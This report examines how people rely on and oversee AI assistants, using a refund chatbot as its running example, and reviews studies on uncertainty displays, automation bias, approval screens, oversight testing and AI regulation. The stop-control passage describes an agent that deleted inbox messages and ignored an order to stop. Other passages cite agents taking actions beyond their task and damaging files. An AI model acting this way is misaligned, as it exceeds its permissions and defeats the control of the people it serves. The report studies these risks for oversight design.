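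In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult questions each, with answers from an imaginary assistant called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that had to be installed within a week. Half first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences. Two of the three recommendations each broke one of the stated requirements. Participants could accept a recommendation or ask for changes.

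The table shows how each display changed the two shares.

| Change | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but" (2023 experiment) | 56% → 48% | 8% → 11% |
| "It's unclear, but" (2023 experiment) | 67% → 52% | 5% → 17% |
| Explanation added (Kim and colleagues) | 78% → 83% | 33% → 22% |
| Sources added (Kim and colleagues) | 78% → 68% | 33% → 27% |
| Explanation and sources added (Kim and colleagues) | 78% → 77% | 33% → 20% |
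| Clarifying questions asked first (Zheng and colleagues) | 39% → 52% | 39% → 24% |

The percentages can't be compared between experiments because the tasks differed too much. In the last row, participants could ask for changes for any reason, so they may have rejected some right answers out of personal taste.

Hedging reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If "It's unclear, but" had the same effect on the refund assistant and appeared on 1,000 answers, customers would accept about 8 fewer wrong answers and reject about 111 more right ones. The hedging figures come from an exploratory analysis, and the 2023 assistant was much weaker than current models. On questions the assistant got wrong, people who saw hedged answers still did worse than people who had no AI and mostly searched the web.

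Adding sources improved both shares, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the assistant was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, but they may have been more careful people. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so they often contradicted the wrong answers. In the kettle example, however, the link would lead to the old returns page and confirm the mistake, so the retailer has to remove outdated pages before it can rely on this display. It could also quote the relevant sentence, which Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred because it made checking easier.

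Explanations made people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, unless the explanation contradicted itself. Participants accepted 83% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 70% when it contradicted itself. A team that edits answers to read smoothly could remove this clue without correcting the mistake.

People who answered clarifying questions were more satisfied and spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds in the other group, but they accepted more wrong recommendations. Reported trust did not differ significantly between the groups, so a trust survey would not have revealed the problem. Those who answered questions accepted 60% of recommendations with a mistake in a part they had been asked about, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. They may have felt that the assistant had already dealt with the parts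 it had asked about.

The refund assistant still has to ask whether the kettle is unused if the policy depends on it. But a customer who has just answered a question may look less closely at the deadline in the assistant's reply, so the retailer could run an extra automatic check on replies that follow a question. Customers are unlikely to notice a wrong deadline themselves. In a pilot with 21 people, Zheng and colleagues found that six noticed a broken requirement but only one noticed a factual error.

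### Longer answers and highlighted passages

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the study, 301 people estimated how likely it was that answers from older models, including GPT-3.5, were right. The models' own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

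The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording, such as "I am not sure", matched the model's confidence. In these cases, people's estimates became better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. However, people did not answer more questions correctly themselves, probably because they lacked the knowledge to improve on the model's answers. A customer who doubts "90 days" has the same problem unless the retailer also provides the current policy or an employee to ask.

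Highlighting shows users which words are uncertain. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), an earlier experiment with difficult questions, compared highlighted words with a permanent disclaimer and with help that gave no direct answer. Highlighting uncertain words and withholding the direct answer both reduced over-reliance, but people took longer. The disclaimer improved reliance the most overall, but only on questions from a law school admission test. People can reason through such questions themselves, but a customer can't find out a return deadline that way.

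*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that ranks doubtful passages in long texts and explains what might be wrong with each. Eighteen participants used both the tool and a comparison version that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. They could make five checks in each version. With the tool, they used an average of 0.13 checks on passages without errors, compared with 1.75 with the labels, and finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. Their judgments were right 72.5% of the time with the tool and 62.5% with the labels, but this difference was not statistically significant in such a small study.

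Some participants stopped paying attention to unmarked text, and one said there was no way they would check an unmarked sentence. The refund assistant's short answers hardly need such a tool. But if the assistant summarises a ten-page warranty, the team should also test for errors in unmarked passages.

### When a refusal is better

Refusing to answer keeps customers from relying on wrong answers, but it also withholds right ones. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), reducing a model's error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of its valid answers. The refund assistant starts with fewer errors and has a fairly good signal, so its 70% rule hands over only 7.4% of the right answers.

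The retailer could have the assistant decline to answer when it is unsure about a deadline or an amount, which customers can't judge for themselves, and pass the question to an employee with the conversation attached. For a less important detail, such as whether the original box is necessary, a hedged answer and a link may be enough. At night, when no employee is available, the assistant should say when someone will reply. Otherwise the customer may keep asking until the assistant gives an answer.

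### Objections to showing uncertainty

People may stop noticing a warning that is always there. The permanent disclaimer in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* had a good result, which suggests that this doesn't happen immediately, but that is little evidence about someone who sees the same sentence every day for a year. The retailer can reduce the risk by reserving its stronger warnings for doubtful answers. Many customers ask about refunds only once or twice a year, so the risk is probably greater for employees who use the assistant daily.

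A harder objection is that hedging shifts responsibility to the user. Ulmer and colleagues point out that people hedge to avoid the consequences of being wrong, and a few participants in the 2023 experiment suspected the AI assistant of doing the same. The objection is right about a warning such as "Please check this information" that doesn't say where to check. It is much weaker if the assistant explains that it found two different deadlines and that an employee will confirm the right one, because the retailer then does the checking. The retailer should also honour a wrong promise whether or not the answer contained a hedge.

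Many users also want a plain answer. In the 2023 experiment, the phrase "I'm not sure, but" reduced people's willingness to rely on the assistant from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. Showing uncertainty selectively would partly address this, since at the 70% threshold nine out of ten customers would still get a plain answer. The others may like a confident tone only until they discover a mistake. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which confident speakers lost credibility when they proved wrong, while trust in speakers who had hedged was more resilient.

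### A test with customers before release

"The assistant communicates uncertainty" is not a testable criterion, because a disclaimer in small print would meet it. The team can instead compare the assistant with and without its planned uncertainty display in a trial with 400 customers, 200 for each version. Each customer handles five realistic cases in random order; the assistant's answer is right in four and wrong in one. Customers can open links or contact an employee, and the team records whether they end up acting on each answer.

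The wrong answers should be a random sample of the assistant's real mistakes, with whatever warning, if any, the system would have shown. If testers add a warning to every wrong answer by hand, the display will look better than it is. The team also sets the limits in advance. Here is an illustrative result.

| Measure | Limit | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | At least 10 percentage points lower | 160 of 200 (80%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |
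| Right answers rejected | At most 5 percentage points higher | 40 of 800 (5%) | 64 of 800 (8%) |

The display passes. The 95% interval for the fall in accepted wrong answers runs from about 6 to 24 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 50 customers per version, the same percentages would give an interval from about −2 to 32 points, which includes zero, so the team couldn't have ruled out that the display had no effect.

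The team should then apply these changes to the real mix of answers, because one in five was wrong in the trial but only one in twenty is wrong in use. Per 1,000 answers, customers would accept about 7.5 fewer wrong ones, which saves $375 at $50 each. They would also reject about 28.5 more right ones. Together, these 36 extra rejections would cost about $180 in contacts with employees, at $5 each, so the display is still worth having.

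Customers in a trial are probably more alert than ordinary customers, so the real share of wrong answers accepted may be higher than 65%. The comparison between the two versions is more dependable than either percentage. If the same people will use the assistant often, the team should repeat the trial with them after a few weeks to see whether they still notice the warning.

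## What makes human oversight work in practice?

A customer who doubts a return deadline usually can't check it alone, so many of the retailer's safeguards rely on an employee. Employees answer questions the assistant passes on, decide on refunds above $50 and can switch payments off. How many errors they prevent depends on what they see, what they know, how much time they have and what they are allowed to do.

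### Four forms of oversight

| Form | What the person sees | What they know | Time | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | The exact payment, the order record, earlier refunds and the current policy | The refund rules and common frauds | Minutes, while the customer waits | Approve, change or refuse the payment |
| Review of selected cases | The question, the draft answer, the current policy and the reason for the selection | The policy and the assistant's usual mistakes | About three minutes a case | Rewrite the answer |
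| Supervision with power to stop | Totals, alarms and a sample of cases | Normal values and what each switch turns off | Seconds, with no other urgent duty | Suspend payments or the whole assistant without asking anyone |
| Appeal afterwards | The conversation, the decision and the policy that applied that day | The policy and the customer's rights | Days, up to a promised deadline | Reverse the decision, pay, and report the fault |

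In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software security, Ghanem (2026) argues that most disputes about human oversight are really about whether a person should approve each action or supervise a system that acts alone within agreed limits. He bases the choice on five properties: how much harm a wrong action does, whether someone can undo it, whether there is time for a competent review, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker can influence the input. He considers reversibility the most important.

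The assistant can pay refunds of up to $50 while a supervisor watches the totals, because the possible harm is small and code can check the order. The retailer still needs the cap on total payments per hour, because fraudsters will try to claim refunds and it will rarely get the money back. An employee approves each refund above $50, since a customer can wait an hour for $200. Customers in both groups can appeal, but they will only report errors they notice and dislike, so appeals won't reveal refunds that customers weren't owed.

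*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person. If the retailer applied its $50 limit to each payment separately, a customer with a $100 kettle could get two $50 refunds without an employee seeing either. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call this a cumulative authorisation failure. The limit should therefore apply to the total for each order.

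### What reviewing 1,000 answers achieves

Suppose the 70% confidence rule selects 1,000 of the day's 10,000 answers for review, including 300 of the 500 wrong ones. The earlier calculation assumed that employees always get these cases right. If they catch only 70% of the wrong answers, they correct 210, and 290 still reach customers. At three minutes a case, the work takes 50 hours a day, or more than seven people on seven-hour shifts. (All these figures are illustrative.)

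errors that reach customers = errors × (1 − share selected × share caught) = 500 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) = 290

| Change | Errors that reach customers | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 290 | 50 |
| Better selection: the 1,000 cases include 400 wrong answers | 220 | 50 |
| Better reviewers: they catch 90% | 230 | 50 |
| Fewer errors: 250 wrong answers, of which 150 are among the 1,000 cases | 145 | 50 |
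| More review: 2,000 cases include 400 wrong answers | 220 | 100 |

Halving the number of errors helps most, but it is also the most ambitious change. A 10% reduction in errors would leave 261 errors, while a 10% improvement in either selection (from 60% to 66%) or reviewers (from 70% to 77%) would leave 269. Preventing errors helps more here because reviewers catch 42% of all errors. If they caught more than half, better selection or better reviewers would help more.

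Improving only the reviewers or only the selection would still leave errors. Perfect reviewers would miss the 200 that nobody selected for review, and perfect selection would leave 150. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, also makes the point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, not only on how competent the reviewers are.

The easiest first step is probably to remove known causes of error. The outdated returns page causes roughly 40 wrong answers a day. If the confidence rule misses all of them, deleting the page would reduce the errors that reach customers from 290 to 250 a day without any extra review.

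The choice of which cases people review can make a large difference to their workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. At 10,000 answers a day, that gap would mean 960 more cases to review each day, or 48 hours of work at three minutes each.

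Reviewers also need enough time to check. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer looked for planted errors in financial figures. It caught a third of them when it could look up one line of the accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. The test did not measure how people perform, but an employee who only has time to check the deadline will also miss errors in the delivery date. Reviewers can introduce errors too. If they wrongly changed 3% of the 700 correct answers they saw, they would add 21 errors.

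### Automation bias

Reviewers may miss errors because they see the machine's suggestion before they form their own view. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. The strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

In a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for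 the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3–19.7). The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may have arisen because the first group received less good advice, rather than because bad advice misled them.

Experience offers some protection against following incorrect AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were incorrect. When the suggestion was incorrect, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

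How well reviewers catch errors also depends on the type of error. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company emissions reports. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. The retailer's reviewers might likewise notice a wrong order number but miss a misapplied exception for damaged goods.

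A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured it. When participants had to supply the correct value themselves, they flagged fewer answers, both correct and incorrect, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. A "wrong" button that requires no explanation may therefore produce more reports, including more mistaken ones.

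Some evidence suggests that automation bias is weaker in real work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and not in four. All four had experts do tasks that matched their jobs, whereas five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, an analysis could not tell the notes of physicians who had received the AI's assessment from those of physicians who hadn't, so there was no sign of wholesale copying. This was an indirect test, however, because the trial didn't plant any errors. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that research on oversight is mostly conceptual work and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. The retailer should therefore treat the published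 catch rates as warnings and measure its own.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy in a second trial. It gave 72 physicians with AI training recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which were wrong. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4–13.9), though the trial can't show which of the two cues helped.

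Ghanem recommends that reviewers form their own judgement before they see the machine's. The retailer could hide the draft until the employee has entered the deadline and the amount. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of 74 studies, suggests that people may also work better with AI if they get explanations and learn afterwards whether their decisions were right.

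### Requests that people approve without reading

AI agents that write code or manage files often ask for permission many times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. The 97% approval rate alone doesn't show that users aren't reading the requests, because most requests are probably harmless.

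Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The experiment shows that a tired human reviewer may add little to an automated check. The software let 116 dangerous commands through, and people caught only 6 (5%). They did worse on these than on the other commands. However, the company sells the automated alternative, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. People who look after their own files might do better.

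*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 US adults who didn't work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. People who were asked about every action blocked 60% of the excessive ones. Another group first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and blocked only 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. They saw 11 requests on average instead of 18, so fewer requests did not lead to stricter decisions. Yan assigned some of the later participants directly to the group with rules, so assignment wasn't fully random.

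People also approve actions carelessly for reasons other than fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns vendors not to interpret repeated approvals as growing trust, since they may reflect habit or pressure to finish. It recommends showing users whether they can undo the action.

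Hossain and colleagues tested what an approval screen should contain. They assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the screen, with 12 requests each. Half of the requests violated the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
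| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information made the biggest difference. The last step may also have helped, but the interval around the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points included zero. For an $80 refund, the screen could show: "This customer has already received $50 for this order. The item arrived 35 days ago, and the limit is 30 days." That takes a few seconds to read, and each part can link to the record that supports it.

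The team shouldn't rely on reviewers' opinions to judge a new interface. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

### Whether people and AI do better together

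In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, −0.35 means that the average result for people with AI is lower than about 64% of the results for the stronger of the two working alone.

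Only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison, and they varied widely. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers did only small checks. But the team's 2024 analysis of mostly older kinds of AI found a similar shortfall (*g* = −0.23).

In a 2024 trial, access to a language model barely improved physicians' diagnostic reasoning. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with access to the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

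Whether human oversight improves results seems to depend heavily on who is better at the task, the person or the AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises the 2024 analysis's finding that where people were better, the combination beat both, but where the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. The refund assistant is right 95% of the time overall but only 70% of the time on the 1,000 answers selected for review. Good selection therefore sends employees the cases where they are most likely to be better than the assistant. If they reviewed every answer instead, they might introduce as many errors as they corrected.

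Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI did different parts of the task, although this was an exploratory comparison between studies. The retailer could test this by having employees answer some of the escalated questions without seeing the draft. It should compare the results of the assistant alone, employees alone, employees who check drafts, and employees who answer only what the assistant passes on, using the same questions for all four.

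### "Human in the loop" as a quality standard

Many teams promise quality by saying there is a human in the loop, meaning that a person takes part before the output has any effect. Wolpers (2026), in *The AI Definition of Done*, argues that this is not a quality standard because it doesn't specify what the person checks. He writes about documents that teams produce with AI, not about AI products. In his example, a weekly update tells a potential customer that a security feature is live, although the team had dropped it three months earlier. A person sent the update, but nobody had agreed to compare the claim with the release notes.

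Wolpers distinguishes approval, which may be just a click, from review, in which a named person reads the text and checks its claims against a source. He would label a document that was approved but not read "AI-automated". A proper standard specifies the claim, the checker, the source and the method. It also has a stop rule, such as returning to manual writing if two updates in a review cycle need corrections.

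He offers no data, but the experiments support his view, since Anthropic's testers were all humans in the loop. For the retailer, the standard might read, "Before approving a refund above $50, the employee checks the amount and delivery date against the order record, and the deadline against the current policy." A written rule doesn't prove that employees follow it.

The best case for keeping a person involved rests on three jobs that don't require approving individual actions. Ghanem accepts that other models, fixed rules and mathematical proofs can do much of the checking, sometimes better than people. But someone still has to decide what the system should do, because a check can only compare an answer with a rule, not establish whether the rule is right. Someone also has to be accountable for the results, and someone has to be able to stop the system from outside in case an attacker or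 a shared fault disables every automatic check.

There is also evidence that experts catch errors when they have the knowledge and time to look. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists judged that 6.5% of an AI system's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations. When they worked with the system, they usually caught these hallucinations, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

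A person who only supervises may gradually lose the ability to step in. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of automation wears down the skills that oversight needs, and that legal duties such as the EU's oversight requirement barely address whether people can realistically meet them. They recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and preserving their professional skills. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, but the remedies are cheap for a retailer. For example, each reviewer could spend one day a week answering customers without the assistant.

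### Testing oversight before release

The team can test its reviewers, its stop control and its queue in a pilot before the full release. The limits below are illustrative.

| Test | Limit |
|---|---|
| Reviewers get 200 planted wrong answers over two weeks, 50 each of four types | They catch at least 140, and at least 25 of each type |
| Reviewers get 200 answers that the team knows are right | They wrongly change at most 10 |
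| A supervisor gets an unannounced alarm and stops payments | One minute from alarm to switch, and no payment more than five seconds later |
| The pilot sends a busy day's questions to the queue | No case waits more than 30 minutes |
| A second employee regrades 100 decisions, including approvals | Reviewers gave a reason for every override, and the second employee agrees with at least 90 decisions |

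Employees should know that they are tested with planted errors but not which cases contain them, and software must stop any planted answer they miss from reaching a customer. If they catch 140 of 200 planted errors, the 95% interval for their catch rate runs from 63% to 76%. Each type of error has its own limit because a team that planted only typos could get a high score without learning whether employees catch policy errors. The team should also spread the planted errors across whole shifts, since people may catch fewer at the end.

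Real errors may be harder to catch than planted ones. Ghanem expresses the problem with a formula from earlier research on software failures:

share of answers that are wrong and slip through = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

Here *b* is the chance that the assistant gets a question wrong, *t* is the chance that a reviewer misses that error, and E is the average over all questions. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same questions are hard for both the assistant and the reviewer. Suppose half the questions are easy, with *b* = 1% and *t* = 10%, and half are hard, with *b* = 9% and *t* = 50%. If reviewers checked every answer, 2.3% of answers would be wrong and slip through. Multiplying the average rates, 5% and 30%, gives only 1.5%, because it ignores that most errors occur on the hard questions, where reviewers miss more. Reviewers would catch 70% of errors planted evenly across all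 questions but only 54% of the assistant's own. If they also caught only 54% of the 300 wrong answers in the queue, 338 errors a day would reach customers instead of 290. Planted errors should therefore include the assistant's real past mistakes.

**The stop control.** Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. The retailer's switch should therefore cut off the payment function in code, and the drill should start while payments are in progress. With a cap of $2,000 an hour, each minute of delay costs up to $33. The team should repeat the drill on a weekend, when the usual supervisor is away. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar measures for AI developers: the share of planted flaws that get past review, and the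 time from an action to its detection, review and repair.

Seven reviewers who spend three minutes on each case finish 140 cases an hour, so a 30-minute limit on waiting allows a queue of 70. If the queue grows longer, the assistant can tell customers when to expect an answer, or the retailer can bring in more staff. If neither happens, reviewers will probably hurry. At 1,200 cases a day, the same 50 hours of review time would leave two and a half minutes for each case.

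An **override** occurs when an employee rejects or changes what the assistant proposed. If reviewers of 1,000 drafts catch 210 of the 300 wrong ones and wrongly change 21 right ones, they override 23%. If that share falls to 5% while regrading still finds that 30% of the drafts are wrong, reviewers are catching at most 50 of the 300, or 17%. A stable share doesn't prove that reviewers are doing good work, because they may be changing right answers and missing wrong ones. Regrading shows whether they are. Under a stop rule, for example, if reviewers catch fewer than half of the planted errors on a topic, employees answer all questions on it without drafts until the team has changed the screen, the training or the staffing and repeated the test.

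## Which of these criteria do laws and standards require?

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required chatbots like the refund assistant to tell customers that they are dealing with AI. The EU will require most of the other criteria only for systems that could seriously harm people, such as software that sorts job applications, and has postponed those rules until December 2027 at the earliest. In the United States, similar rules bind federal agencies and makers of medical devices, but not ordinary retailers. Older law on misleading statements can still make the retailer pay for what its assistant tells customers.

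### Whom the EU's AI Act binds, and from when

The AI Act sorts systems by risk. It bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict rules for high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring among these uses. A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot. For chatbots outside these categories, the main requirement is to tell users they are interacting with AI.

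Under the Act, a provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system in its work. The retailer is both, even though another company supplies the model. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the Act also covers providers outside the EU if people in the EU use the output. An American retailer with customers in France therefore has to consider it.

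The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them with an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had made compliance harder than expected. The dates below come from the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended text, and from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline.

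| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Notice to people who interact with AI, and most other general rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of generated content by systems already on the market before August; the ninth ban |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

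Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The law firm Cuatrecasas discusses this grace period in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A new model might count as a significant design change, so a team that relies on the exemption should get legal advice before it switches models.

### What high-risk systems must meet

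**Limitations.** The provider must write technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. The documentation is mainly for the authorities, while the instructions for use are for deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and the risks of foreseeable misuse. Where appropriate, they must also give results for particular groups of people. Under such a rule, the nurses in Google's Thai eye-disease trial should have received a warning about poor images. The Omnibus simplifies the documentation for small and medium-sized companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

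**Accuracy.** Providers must test a system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page. This is close to an eval with a pass mark that the team sets in advance. Providers must also declare the system's accuracy and how they measured it, according to the Commission's *Article 15* page. The Act sets no minimum for accuracy or for the number of test cases, so the provider of a CV sorter could choose a pass mark of 85% or 95%, as long as it can defend the figure as appropriate.

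**Uncertainty.** The instructions must, "where applicable", help deployers interpret the output. The Act doesn't generally require a confidence signal for individual answers, or proof that such a signal can separate right answers from wrong ones. A provider could therefore declare 95% accuracy and present every output with the same certainty.

**Human oversight.** According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it, and stop the system safely. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. Deployers must assign oversight to competent, trained people with the authority to act. The law firm DLA Piper recommends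 recording overrides and looking for patterns in them.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) questions whether the law should regulate automation bias itself instead of only requiring awareness of it. The trial in Pakistan supports this concern, since its physicians had all been taught to evaluate AI output critically. A provider could meet the awareness requirement with a warning and some training, without knowing what share of errors reviewers catch.

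**Monitoring and withdrawal.** Providers must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 72* page. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the plan, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 72 itself, but the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed. It therefore probably has little practical effect before December 2027. Providers must also correct, disable or withdraw a system that breaks the rules, but the Act does not explicitly require them to rehearse this.

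Technical standards are supposed to turn these general duties into specific ones. Authorities presume that a provider meets the matching requirements if it follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has requested and published in its Official Journal. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research reports that the first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026 and the others were still in development. Until the rest appear, each provider has to work out for itself what an "appropriate" threshold is.

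### Telling customers that they are dealing with AI

The duty to notify users applies to the refund assistant. The provider must design the system so that people know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission wants companies to interpret this exception narrowly. It published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), which explain the duty, less than two weeks before the duty took effect.

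*Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, summarises the guidelines. "You are interacting with an AI system" is clear enough, but "I am a digital assistant" or a line in the terms of use is not. If a customer asks whether they are talking to AI, the system must tell them. The law firm CMS recommends showing a customer-service chatbot's notice at the start of the conversation, with a visible AI icon. Cursor's support bot would need such a notice in the EU today.

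The duty does not apply when an employee uses AI to draft a reply, then reviews and sends it. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the employee must have checked that particular answer, and the mere possibility of review is not enough. The retailer therefore needs a notice in the chat, where the assistant answers directly, but not for a support email that an employee has reviewed and sent.

Providers of systems that generate text must also mark that text in a way that software can detect. Exceptions include source code and short strings of numbers, but a normal answer about refunds probably falls under the rule. The retailer should ask its model supplier whether the model's output already carries a suitable mark and whether the mark survives the retailer's own processing. If the assistant was on the market before August 2026, the marking duty has applied since 2 December. Breaching either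 duty can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although authorities can take a smaller company's size into account.

A tester can check the notice in seconds by opening the chat. But the notice doesn't include any information about how reliable the answers are. A customer who knows that the assistant is AI may still wrongly believe they have 90 days to return a kettle.

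### Rules for US government agencies

The US has no general law like the AI Act, but federal agencies follow memo M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Software that decides who gets a disability benefit would qualify.

For such systems, agencies must test before use, assess the likely impact, monitor performance, train the operators, provide human oversight, and offer a way to appeal. The memo gave agencies until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. A second memo, M-26-04 of December 2025, covers the purchase of language models. Agencies must obtain documents such as model or system cards from suppliers, and users must have a way to report bad output. A retailer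 that sells its assistant to an agency may therefore find some of these requirements in its contract.

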